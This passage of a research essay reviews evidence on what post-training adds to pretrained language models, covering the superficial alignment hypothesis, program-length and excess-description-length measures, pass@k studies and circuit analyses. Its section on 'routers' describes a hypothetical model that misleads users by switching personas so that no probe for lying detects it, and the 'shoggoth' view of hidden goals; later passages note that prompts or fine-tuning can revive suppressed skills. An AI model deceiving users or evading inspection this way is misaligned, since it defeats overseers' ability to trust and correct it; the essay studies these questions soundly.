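The main objection is that many abilities go on improving long after a model has picked up the right style. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on increasing amounts of data for mathematics, coding, following instructions and answering questions that take several steps. Performance $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law:

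$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

If $b$ were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. The law must eventually fail, since accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent. They had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error and found that formatting stopped improving after about 100 examples, while errors in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling.

They also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples, and it solved 14.7 percent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. When they fine-tuned it on 1,000 worked mathematics examples instead, it solved 46.5 percent. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two models' answers, it chose the LIMA-trained model's on 84.4 percent of the problems and the mathematics-trained model's on 0.24 percent. Preference tests like the ones Zhou and colleagues relied on can therefore miss a large difference in ability.

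Another experiment used 100 news events that occurred after Llama 3's training data ended. After fine-tuning on these events, the base model answered 37 percent of questions that combined an event with another fact. A model that had first practiced such questions on older material answered 55 percent. Fine-tuning can therefore add facts and help a model use them, but *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) describes learning from small specialized collections after pretraining as highly data-inefficient.

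These results refute the hypothesis as Raghavendra and colleagues state it, which is that knowledge comes entirely from pretraining and that a few examples saturate performance on a task. Zhou and colleagues made a weaker claim. They wrote "almost entirely" and predicted only that a small set of examples could tune a model sufficiently. A rising curve also doesn't show why performance improves. More examples might teach a model a new method, or might make it more reliable at a method it already used some of the time. Raghavendra and colleagues themselves write that models improve their reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively". In the earlier result, training thirteen parameters raised a model's score on similar problems by 15 points, which suggests that reliability alone can account for a large improvement.

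In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, Lambert calls the superficial alignment hypothesis wrong because post-training does much more than adjust style. For example, reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can get a base model to write long chains of reasoning and score higher on many other tests. But he also thinks post-training mostly extracts and amplifies behaviors the base model already has. He accepts that it can teach new skills, but says it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new. He objects to the word "superficial" much more than to the idea that abilities come from pretraining.

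Zhou and colleagues never defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "superficial", yet *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) still calls their idea a dominant perspective. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), Chen and colleagues propose counting as superficial whatever a base model gains when developers retrain only its final output layer. By that standard, learning to solve GSM8K problems is not superficial. But the standard seems too narrow, since a network could compute an answer in its middle layers and need a small change there to use it.

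### Measuring the addition in bits

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) replaced the hypothesis's undefined terms with the length of a program. Suppose someone has a base model and wants to solve 70 percent of GSM8K. They may write any program, including one that runs, prompts or trains the model. Every instruction, example and weight change in the program counts toward its length, but the base model and standard software libraries do not. The shorter the program they need, the more pretraining has already contributed to solving the task.

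More exactly, a task $T$ consists of a set of inputs, the probability of each input, and a rule for scoring outputs. Let $\theta$ be the model's weights and $\text{score}_T(P_\theta)$ the average score of a program $P$ that can use them. The complexity of reaching a score of at least $\delta$ is

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

$C(T_\delta)$ is the same quantity for programs without access to a model. The hypothesis is then that, for many useful tasks, $C(T_\delta)$ is large and $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ is small, even when $\delta$ is fairly high. Vergara-Browne and colleagues saw no principled way to choose a threshold for "small", so they plot program length against score instead of setting one.

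This gives them a reply to Raghavendra and colleagues. A task can take very few bits to do well but many to do almost perfectly, so performance that keeps rising with more data is compatible with the hypothesis. The reply works, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because they can answer any finding that a task needs a long program by saying that the target score was too high.

No general procedure can find the shortest program that reaches the target, but the length of any program that reaches it is an upper bound on the complexity. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built such programs using methods that correspond to the older arguments for the hypothesis.

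For arguments like those of Lin and colleagues, the program stores a prompt and puts it before every question. For arguments like those of Zhou and colleagues, it stores some training examples and fine-tunes the model on them each time it runs, before answering the questions. The remaining programs store an adapter, a set of LoRA weights that the researchers trained beforehand. They stored each weight in 16 bits, or fewer when a variant of LoRA could learn to use less precision.

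They measured stored text by how well the model itself can compress it. A token to which the model gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a stretch of text $x$ costs about

$$-\sum_t \log_2 p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

A predictable example therefore takes little space to store. Each method gives only an upper bound, because a better prompt, a better choice of examples or a more compact adapter might exist that nobody has tried. Prompts did best at the shortest lengths, stored examples at intermediate lengths, and adapters at the longest.

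### What the programs achieved

The experiments used SmolLM3 3B and two sizes of Olmo3, all with openly documented training. With only a minimal script to help them, the pretrained models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 percent of GSM8K. These are some of the results from adding more help. IFEval tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions, such as writing only in lowercase.

| Pretrained model | Task | Program length | Score |
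|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3 32B | GSM8K | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) | 72.2% |
| Olmo3 32B | GSM8K | 1.2 million bits (151 KB) | 78.4% |
| Olmo3 7B | GSM8K | 5 million bits (0.6 MB) | 67.6%, its best |
| Olmo3 7B | IFEval | 25 million bits (3 MB) | 68.5%, its best |
| SmolLM3 3B | GSM8K | 50 billion bits (6.2 GB) | 58.4%, its best |

The 4,358 bits are about the size of a short paragraph of plain text, and most of them may be ordinary code. The scripts for the prompting methods take about 3,700 bits. The best programs of this length usually used one of these scripts, and if this one did, only about 650 bits were left for the compressed prompt.

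At the other extreme, 50 billion bits is roughly what it takes to store all three billion of SmolLM3's weights at 16 bits each, so the best program in effect contained a complete fine-tuned model. This bound is probably very loose. The researchers trained the fully fine-tuned models on the whole dataset, which compresses to about 30 million bits. A program that stored the compressed dataset and repeated the training run should arrive at nearly the same weights and would be more than a thousand times shorter. The bound is therefore not good evidence that SmolLM3 needed gigabytes of new information.

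After post-training, SmolLM3's best score on GSM8K rose to 82.8 percent, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) hardly improved performance for either SmolLM3 or Olmo3 7B. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that post-training shortens the program needed to reach the strong performance that pretraining makes possible.

There are several reasons for caution. Both models' post-training included training data for GSM8K and IFEval, which could explain part of the effect, though the evaluation also included two other tasks to help separate this out. The pretrained checkpoints came from the end of the first stage of training. SmolLM3 then trained on another 3.2 trillion tokens before post-training began, and some of the improvement may have happened during that period. SmolLM3's post-training was also large, using 37.5 billion distinct tokens, 50,000 times as many as LIMA's.

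A short program for a post-trained model cannot show that the model's abilities came from pretraining. If post-training had taught the model arithmetic from scratch, the program needed afterwards would be just as short. Only program lengths measured from the pretrained weights are evidence of where an ability came from, and those were short for good performance but much longer for the best performance.

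### Whether few bits rule out a new circuit

If the short program is a prompt, no weights change, so the network reaches the score with the circuits it already has. This is strong evidence about the base model, though a fine-tuned version might solve the same problems differently. If the program contains training examples, it specifies a training run, which may form new circuits.

Task complexity puts no limit on how long a program runs, so it doesn't count the work done in training. In the made-up task of saying whether the number of letters in a film review is divisible by seven, a few lines of code could count the letters in any number of reviews, label each one and train the model on the results. The program would be short, but the network would probably have to form a new computation to do the task. (The program could also just count the letters and ignore the model, so the task has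 low complexity with or without pretraining.) A short program was also enough to train the networks that learned Go without human games, since the rules and the training code take up little space.

What a short program does limit is the information that comes from outside. Suppose a program $P$ turns the weights $\theta$ into $\theta'$, and let $K(\theta' \mid \theta)$ be the length of the shortest program that outputs $\theta'$ when given $\theta$. Then

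$$K(\theta' \mid \theta) \leq \text{len}(P) + c$$

where $c$ is a small constant. The fine-tuned weights can differ from the originals in billions of places and still satisfy this, because training works out those changes from the examples and the old weights. In the same way, the axioms of geometry fit on a page, but a great deal follows from them that takes work to find.

A fine-tuning change that takes many bits to describe doesn't necessarily involve a new circuit, either. A thousand random phone numbers take thousands of bits to store, but a network might store them with the same mechanism it uses for other facts.

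A change that takes few bits can also have serious consequences. Only 13 of LIMA's 1,000 training examples involved toxic or malicious requests, yet the model responded safely to 80 percent of 30 sensitive test prompts. An equally small set of examples might make a model respond unsafely. Calling either change "superficial" would mislead a safety inspector, who is concerned with how the model then behaves.

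Vergara-Browne and colleagues first hoped to study the hypothesis by using sparse autoencoders to track how features change during fine-tuning. They gave up after some months because autoencoders trained on the same checkpoint found vastly different features. Their measure avoids that problem because it doesn't examine the network's internals. The same is true of excess description length, a related measure meant to distinguish eliciting an ability from teaching it.

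### How the hypothesis differs from persona selection

The two views fit together well. If a base model already represents many characters, choosing one of them should take very little information. In the earlier example, the malicious programmer started with a probability of 0.02, and selecting an option with that probability takes only $\log_2(1/0.02)$, or about 5.6 bits. Persona selection therefore predicts that short programs can make large changes to a model's character. Finding such programs would not establish persona selection, however, since a few bits could switch a model from forum posts to tidy answers even if it represented no particular character.

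Persona selection and the superficial alignment hypothesis make different predictions about side effects. In the earlier example, persona selection predicted that training on insecure code would affect medical advice only if users had not asked for insecure code. The replies have the same format and contain the same knowledge in both cases, so the superficial alignment hypothesis gives no reason to expect a difference.

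New abilities learned in post-training are a bigger problem for the superficial alignment hypothesis than for persona selection. The hypothesis would be false if post-training regularly taught models skills that no short program could draw out of the base model. Persona selection could still be true in that case, just as it is compatible with post-training having to teach tool-calling syntax.

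## The view that fine-tuning can build new machinery

Reinforcement learning can build skilled, goal-directed computation in a network that starts with none. The chess and Go networks that Marks and colleagues cite started from random weights, so their skill could not have come from characters learned in pretraining. Post-training also uses reinforcement learning, so it could in principle build something similar in a language model.

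Reinforcement learning may have a much harder time building new machinery in a language model than in a network that plays Go. When a Go network plays against a copy of itself, one side wins, so even a random network gets useful feedback. A language model learns nothing from a mathematics problem that it always fails. Suppose it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and training allows eight attempts at each problem. The chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.999^8$, or about 0.8 percent. Common training methods compare each attempt with the others at the same problem, so eight failures leave the model unchanged. Reinforcement learning therefore mostly strengthens what the model already does occasionally. It might still build a new skill in stages, if training on easier problems enables the model to solve harder ones occasionally.

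More post-training gives these stages more time to accumulate, which fits the earlier point that much heavier post-training would leave more room for goals that belong to no character. Marks and colleagues also describe an opposing effect, in which text about existing AI assistants ends up in the pretraining data of later models. Those models then have a fuller representation of what an assistant is, so post-training has more to reuse.

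### Shoggoths, operating systems and routers

Fine-tuning could build new machinery without replacing the characters. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities that differ mainly in how much agency the network has apart from the characters it writes. They use "agency" to mean, roughly, having preferences about the future and acting on them.

At one extreme, people on AI forums picture a language model as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction. On this view, the network has its own goals, perhaps very unlike human ones, and plays the Assistant only to further those goals. Understanding the Assistant would not be enough to predict the system's behavior, because the network could override the character. Marks and colleagues compare this to an actor playing Hamlet who makes the character call for higher pay for actors. In a situation very different from training, the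 network might stop playing the Assistant altogether.

The operating system view, at the other extreme, holds that the network is a simulation engine with no goals and that all goal-directed behavior comes from the characters it simulates. In the strict version, a post-trained network still only predicts text. A looser version allows small additions, such as a filter that blocks certain content whichever character is speaking.

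Something like that filter seems to exist. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a document without chat formatting that began listing instructions for making anthrax and broke off at the second step. The model changed the subject every time, which a pure text predictor would not do. This is evidence against the strict version, but a shoggoth that had absorbed the Assistant's preferences would also change the subject.

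The way post-trained models continue more ordinary text is evidence against strong versions of the shoggoth view. When Claude Opus 4.6 received "Please write me a poem about cats" without chat formatting, it treated the line as part of a programming notebook and wrote the rest of the file. Marks and colleagues report that post-trained models usually continue documents much as base models do, with no sign of goals of their own. This is only moderate evidence, since goals formed during chat training might be active only in chats.

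The router view falls between these extremes. On this view, post-training builds a new mechanism that chooses which character the model writes as, and its choices can serve a goal that none of the characters has. For example, if developers train a model to maximize engagement, the network might learn to search through its characters for one that holds the user's attention, even if none of them wants attention.

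Marks and colleagues expect such a router to be simple compared with the characters. It might not work in situations far from its training, so its "goal" would probably be easy to predict from that training. Every reply would still come from some character. These limits seem less certain for a router with much more training, because it could become more sophisticated.

They also show how a router could deceive people. Suppose a base model can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, who knows about nothing after 2020. Developers then train it to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to write as a version of Alice who lies. Or it might write as Alice but switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would truthfully say he doesn't know what happened, so the system would mislead the user without any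 character lying.

In the mixture formula, the switch to Bob changes only the weights $p(k \mid x)$ and leaves both characters as they were, so the formula treats it as pure selection. But the network also needs a mechanism that detects questions about the 2024 Olympics and switches characters in response. That mechanism may be new, so selecting among existing characters can require new machinery.

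An inspector who looked for a direction that tracks lying might find nothing unusual. Follow-up questions could work better. If the user asks about an event from 2022 right after the denial, a lying Alice should know the answer and Bob should not, although the network might switch back to Alice in time to answer.

### Chess and ciphers

Most of the evidence about new machinery concerns capabilities, because what a model can do is easier to measure than whether it has goals. Two studies from 2025 conflict. Donoway and colleagues' small models seemed to learn chess puzzles from scratch, while Guo and colleagues' models struggled with unfamiliar ciphers.

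In *Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data*, Fauber (2024) fine-tuned pretrained models with 28 million and 125 million parameters on 1,000 to 1,000,000 examples. The models learned to propose legal chess moves and solve chess problems. Models this small probably picked up little chess in pretraining, so fine-tuning must have supplied most of the skill.

However, there is good reason to doubt that high puzzle scores show a general grasp of chess. *Generalization or Memorization* (2026) presents KinGPT, a model with 25 million parameters that can only solve chess puzzles. It beat recent open chess-trained language models on a large sample of beginner-level puzzles, apparently by matching patterns. This matters less for whether fine-tuning builds new circuits, because a circuit that matches board patterns to moves is still new if the base model had nothing like it.

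The cipher result is weaker evidence, since a failure to learn shows only that a particular kind and amount of training was not enough. Ciphers may also be unusually hard, because many of them work on individual letters, while language models process tokens that usually contain several letters. The two findings are compatible if fine-tuning can build a new skill but needs a lot of suitable data.

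### Many attempts at the same problem

The same disagreement exists about reasoning. Reinforcement learning makes models much better at mathematics and programming, but they might be getting more reliable at solving problems that their base models could already solve occasionally. To check, researchers give both models many attempts. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a certain problem with probability $p$ each time, then for that problem

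$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves problem A 20 percent of the time and problem B 2 percent of the time. After training, it solves A 90 percent of the time but B only 0.01 percent. These numbers are invented, and they give the following averages over the two problems:

| Attempts | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 16 | 62% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 51% |

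With one attempt, the trained model does four times as well as the base model. With 256 attempts, the base model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model rarely solves B.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models were better when $k$ was small, but the original models caught up and overtook them as $k$ rose to the tens or hundreds. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percent ahead at $k = 128$. (In programming and visual reasoning, the starting models had already had some fine-tuning, so only the mathematics results compare true base models.)

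On a set of competition mathematics problems, the base model solved nearly every problem that the trained model solved. In a check of only two problems, the base model gave the trained model's solutions about as high a probability as its own more typical ones.

With enough attempts, a model will get some answers right by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. Of the 25 grade-school problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5 percent of attempts, 24 had at least one properly reasoned solution. Luck is even less likely to explain success in programming, where the code has to pass a set of tests.

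Longer training strengthened the pattern. In one run, the share of training problems solved on the first attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while pass@256 fell. Allowing 32 attempts per problem during training instead of eight helped only slightly. Adding a KL penalty, which Korbak and colleagues had argued preserves a model's variety, left first-attempt accuracy about the same but greatly lowered pass@128. So more reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily produce more new abilities. But Yue and colleagues leave open whether much larger runs would overtake the base model, and developers have since devoted a larger share of their compute to reinforcement learning.

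Distillation, which is fine-tuning on solutions written by a stronger model, had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek R1's solutions still solved many more problems than its base model as $k$ increased. Yue and colleagues conclude that it had learned new ways of reasoning from R1.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also reports gains beyond the base model. Its method first samples many solutions to find which problems are at the edge of the model's ability. A teacher then guides the model on those problems and on harder ones, and reinforcement learning consolidates what the model has learned. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. The result suggests that post-training as a whole can take a model beyond its base, though it doesn't show that rewards alone can, since the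 new reasoning patterns came from a teacher.

Pass@k measures only what a model can produce, not how the network produces it. Suppose a solution takes 50 steps and the base model gets each step right 90 percent of the time. It will complete the solution in 0.5 percent of attempts, for a pass@256 of about 73 percent. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 99 percent, it will succeed in 61 percent of attempts. The base model could already solve the problem, so by this measure training has added nothing. But the network now makes a tenth as many mistakes per step, so something in it must be better at telling good steps from bad ones. Training may have strengthened a mechanism for this that the base model already had, or formed a new one.

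### How to reason and when

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested whether base models already contain the steps that trained models use. They studied thinking models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and worked in three stages:

1. They trained a small sparse autoencoder on a thinking model's activations, averaged over each sentence. It had only 5 to 15 entries, so each had to stand for a broad kind of reasoning step.
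2. For each kind of step, they trained a steering vector for the base model, which pushed it toward the tokens that the thinking model would choose.
3. They let the base model write solutions while the thinking model ran alongside. Wherever the two disagreed about the next token, the autoencoder identified the kind of step the thinking model was taking, and the matching vector steered the base model.

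They then measured how much of the gap in accuracy between the two models this closed. Three of the thinking models came from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. Here are their results on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems:

| Thinking model | Training | Base model | Steered base model | Thinking model's score | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
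| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Across three benchmarks, steering closed about 76 percent of the gap for the four models trained only with reinforcement learning, and 11 percent for the four distilled models. In the first group, steering affected only about 5 to 12 percent of tokens. The particular directions mattered, because the base model did worse with random vectors of the same length than with no steering at all.

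Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps that its base model can already carry out, while distillation teaches new steps or substantially changes existing ones. They acknowledge that their method may have failed to find good vectors for the distilled models. But Yue and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a completely different method, which makes the conclusion more credible.

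The evidence that base models can already reason is stronger than the evidence that training adds little. In these experiments, the thinking model was used to choose where to steer and which vector to apply, and its token choices were the training target for both the vectors and the steering strength. The base model could carry out the reasoning steps, but a trained network had to determine when. That may depend on a new circuit, but the experiment doesn't test this. Such a circuit would work much like a router, except that it would choose among reasoning steps instead of characters.

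### Reweighting or enlarging what a model can reach

The results on distillation suggest that the common description of supervised fine-tuning as imitation and reinforcement learning as discovery is almost backwards, at least for reasoning. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) argues that neither label settles what training does. It proposes looking at a model's accessible support, the set of behaviors the model can practically produce with limited sampling, search and training. Post-training elicits a capability if it makes behaviors in this set more likely, and creates one if it enlarges the set.

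They base this on an analogy with free energy, a quantity in physics that combines a system's energy and entropy. In their version, replies that training favors have low energy, and moving away from the base model adds a penalty. If a reply's energy is its negative reward, minimizing free energy is the same as maximizing reward with a KL penalty.

A rare reply therefore becomes more likely than a common one when its advantage in reward, divided by the penalty strength $\beta$, exceeds the logarithm of the odds against it. If the rare reply starts out 1,000 times less likely, that logarithm is about 6.9, so a reply with a one-point advantage overtakes the common one once $\beta$ falls below about 0.14. Near that value, a small change in training can make the model switch from one reply to the other. So a sudden jump in performance is not good evidence that fine-tuning built new machinery,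 since the model may have been able to give both replies all along.

For supervised fine-tuning, Li and Liu choose the energy so that the best solution exactly matches the training examples. Like the KL-penalty formula, this fits almost any outcome, so their division of cases does most of the work:

- **Elicitation from demonstrations:** the base model already behaves as desired fairly reliably, and training makes it more consistent.
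- **Tail reweighting:** the behavior is rare, but it appears if the base model gets enough attempts.
- **Barrier-crossing discovery:** success depends on a series of unlikely steps that ordinary sampling seldom gets through.
- **Unsupported behavior:** the base model never produces the behavior, so training has nothing to reinforce unless new information comes from elsewhere.

Li and Liu expect that training with rewards will cross a barrier only with help, such as search, feedback on intermediate steps, or tools. For example, the system that learned Go from scratch combined its network with a search through possible moves. The search found better moves than the network would have chosen alone, and the system then trained the network to choose them.

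The boundary between a rare behavior and one behind a barrier is not sharp. In the example of the 50-step solution, the base model succeeded once in about 200 attempts. If the solution took 200 steps and the model was just as good at each one, it would succeed less than once in a billion attempts, and the problem would be behind a barrier.

### Whether "accessible" needs a sampling budget

Li and Liu accept that what counts as accessible depends on the base model, the way of sampling from it, the way of scoring its replies and the compute budget. For example, a base model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has about a 2.5 percent chance of solving it within 256 attempts and a 95 percent chance within 30,000. Training that made the solution reliable would look like creation with a budget of 256 attempts and elicitation with a budget of 30,000. With an unlimited budget, nothing would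 count as creation, because even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, as Yue and colleagues point out.

For long answers, it may be enough to report the probability without choosing a budget. One chance in 10,000 is $\log_2 10{,}000$, or about 13 bits. Producing one particular 500-token solution by picking tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 is about 8,300 bits. Many other solutions would also be correct, but the difference is so large that sensible cutoffs would often lead to the same conclusion.

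Repeated sampling is a poor test when the answers are short. Suppose a base model is asked whether the number of letters in a film review is divisible by seven. If it says "yes" 20 percent of the time regardless of the review, it will soon give the right answer by chance. A more useful test is whether "yes" becomes more likely when it is correct. If it doesn't, the model's answers give no sign that it is counting letters, however many attempts it gets. This test needs no sampling, but it requires a short list of possible answers.

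A different approach is to measure how much a model has to learn. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define excess description length (EDL) for a model that trains on $n$ labeled examples:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - n\, L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of bits needed to encode the correct label $y_i$ using the model's predictions just before it trains on that example. $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the final model's average number of bits per label on new examples. The difference estimates how much useful information the model took in from the training data.

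Suppose two models each need 1 bit per label at the start and 0.1 bits after 1,000 examples. The first reaches 0.1 after five examples, so its EDL is about $5 \times 0.9$, or 4.5 bits. The second improves steadily over all 1,000, so its EDL is about 450 bits. The first model probably had the ability already, while the second had to learn it.

Experiments support the general idea. *Bits That Count* reports that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and that a single example is sometimes enough for elicitation. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and that training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95 percent of it.

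EDL also avoids two problems with measuring program length. A short program can label any number of film reviews by counting the letters in each, but a model that needs many of those labels to learn the task will still have a high EDL. Memorizing random phone numbers adds almost nothing to EDL, because it doesn't help the model predict new ones.

However, EDL depends on the training method. The same model and data can give different values with a different learning rate, so researchers have to fix a training method instead of a sampling budget. Donoway and colleagues also warn that models often learn the format of an answer first, which can look like learning the task, and they recommend scoring only the answer itself. The definition assumes labeled examples, but in reinforcement learning the model writes its own solutions and receives only a score, so EDL can't directly settle the dispute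 over reasoning.

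## Whether pretrained computations survive fine-tuning

Jain and colleagues looked directly at what fine-tuning changes inside small networks whose starting skills they had chosen. The idea of a wrapper comes from these experiments.

### Counting one letter and then another

Researchers trained a transformer with about 3 million parameters on strings of the letters a, b and c generated from an artificial grammar. Tokens at the start of each string specified a task, such as counting the a's in the last 40 positions. The researchers then fine-tuned the transformer to count only b's.

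In one version of the experiment, the network had to count b's in 30 percent of the counting examples in pretraining. In another, it had to count b's in only 0.1 percent of them and a's in the rest.

They also planted a shortcut. In some sets of fine-tuning strings, b always occurred exactly once more than a. If $f(x)$ is the number of a's in string $x$, a network that can count only a's can then answer with

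$$g(f(x)) = f(x) + 1$$

This gives the right answer, 8, for a string with 7 a's and 8 b's, but it also gives 8 for a string with 7 a's and 3 b's, which is wrong. $f$ is the pretrained capability and $g$ is the wrapper. Jain and colleagues could often trace the wrapper to specific components in the later half of the network.

A pretrained capability is called strongly relevant to a new task if some function $g$ can turn its output into the right answer for every input, and weakly relevant if this works only for the fine-tuning examples. If the number of a's is correlated with the number of b's in those examples, counting a's is weakly relevant to counting b's, because it gives the right answer only while the correlation holds.

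The network with almost no practice on b's did well on new strings only if they had the same correlation, so it probably used the shortcut. The network with more practice learned to count b's properly as long as some of the fine-tuning strings broke the correlation. Even this network was not very accurate before fine-tuning, so it must have learned part of the skill during fine-tuning.

### Signs of the old skill

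Jain and colleagues searched the shortcut networks for neurons whose removal should most improve the counting of a's. After fine-tuning with a low learning rate (small training steps), deleting 5 to 15 of these neurons restored the old skill and made the networks worse at counting b's. So only a small part of the network was keeping the old count from reaching the output. The new skill may still have involved more than those neurons, because deleting a few parts of a large circuit can also break it. The errors on strings without the correlation are better evidence that the networks were only adding one.

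Linear probes could still recover the number of a's from the fine-tuned networks' activations, usually about as accurately as from the original network's. Accuracy fell only when Jain and colleagues used a higher learning rate to fine-tune a network with little pretraining on b's, so fine-tuning had probably damaged the old computation in that network.

They also tried reverse fine-tuning, training the fine-tuned network on its original task again. When pretraining had included plenty of practice on b's, the network relearned to count a's within 100 to 1,000 steps. A network with little such practice took about 3,000 steps. A network that had learned only to count b's needed 4,500 steps to learn to count a's, and succeeded only at the higher learning rate. The fastest relearning is strong evidence that the old skill survived. The 3,000-step result is weaker evidence, since a network that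 kept only parts of the skill might also relearn it somewhat faster than one that never had it.

Whether the old skill appeared could depend on the wording of the request. In another experiment, three tokens all meant "count", but two of them appeared only with a's in pretraining. Jain and colleagues then used the third token to fine-tune the network to count b's. Afterward, the network could no longer count a's when prompted with that token, but it counted them perfectly when prompted with either of the other two, provided that pretraining had included enough examples of counting b's. They compare this to a jailbreak, in which an unusual prompt gets a model to do something its training had seemed to remove.

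### Stories without twists

To check these results on ordinary language, Jain and colleagues trained a model with 91 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each story came with instructions, such as to include a twist. They then fine-tuned the model in several ways to stop it from writing twists. One method removed all stories with twists from the data and gave stories without twists the instruction to include one.

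After this training, a classifier found twists in 12 percent of the stories that the model wrote when asked for one. It found the same share in stories from a control model whose pretraining data had contained no twists, so many of these were probably classification errors. The researchers then trained both models on stories with twists:

| Training steps | Model trained to stop writing twists | Control model |
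|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The first model had a clear head start, although both initially behaved the same way. Probes on its activations could also still detect whether a story contained a twist, nearly as well as before fine-tuning. This evidence is less direct, because a model might recognize a twist without being able to write one.

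Jain and colleagues warn that developers could accidentally remove a safety wrapper by fine-tuning a model on a seemingly harmless task that uses the suppressed skill.

### Keeping track of what is in each box

These networks were far smaller than commercial language models and learned much simpler tasks. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 7B and three models fine-tuned from it, either by other developers or by themselves. They told each model what was in seven boxes, with sentences such as "The apple is in Box F", and then asked what one of the boxes contained.

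They found a circuit of 72 attention heads that could do this task in Llama as well as the whole model could. Some of the heads work out where in the text the right object appeared and pass on its position. Others use the position to fetch the object itself. To test whether the same circuit worked in the fine-tuned models, the researchers replaced the output of every other attention head with its average:

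| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy with only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat 7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat 7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored 1 percent or less, so the original circuit had survived. The circuit also worked better in the arithmetic-trained models than in Llama, but it accounted for only 6 or 7 of the 16 points those models had gained. The test kept every MLP in place, so some of the improvement may have come from changes in the MLPs.

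When Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits directly in the arithmetic-trained models, they found 175 heads in each, including nearly all of the original 72. The additional heads did the same jobs as the old ones. Fine-tuning had therefore done more than strengthen the original heads, since it enlarged the circuit, but it hadn't changed how the circuit tracks objects.

In a final experiment, the researchers ran Llama and a fine-tuned model on the same prompts and copied activations from the fine-tuned model into Llama. Copying only the outputs of the heads that fetch the object raised Llama's accuracy to the fine-tuned model's level. Those outputs also depend on what the fine-tuned model's earlier layers had computed, so the result doesn't show that only these heads had improved.

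### How preference training reduces toxic text

Arithmetic training improved a skill that Llama already had, whereas safety training usually tries to suppress one. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) to write less toxic text, then looked for what had changed.

Their explanation concerns the neurons in the MLPs. Neuron $i$ has a key vector $k_i$, which determines when it is active, and a value vector $v_i$, which it adds to the residual stream. Leaving out bias terms, an MLP computes

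$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

where $\sigma$ is close to zero for most negative inputs and grows with positive ones. Lee and colleagues trained a probe to recognize toxic text and selected the 128 value vectors that were most closely aligned with it. Many of these made insults and swear words more likely.

DPO reduced the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 while barely changing its weights. The toxic value vectors remained, but their neurons were less active. According to Lee and colleagues, many tiny changes in earlier layers together added an offset $\delta$ to the residual stream $x$. This made $k_i \cdot (x + \delta)$ smaller than $k_i \cdot x$ for the toxic neurons, where $k_i$ is a neuron's key vector, so the model bypassed them.

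Multiplying the key vectors of just seven toxic neurons by ten, in an attempt to undo the training, raised the toxicity score to 0.458. This shows that the neurons can still produce toxic text. But in the formula above, multiplying $k_i$ by ten doesn't change which inputs have a positive $k_i \cdot x$. It only makes the neuron respond more strongly to them. The experiment therefore can't establish that DPO reduced toxicity by making these neurons less active.

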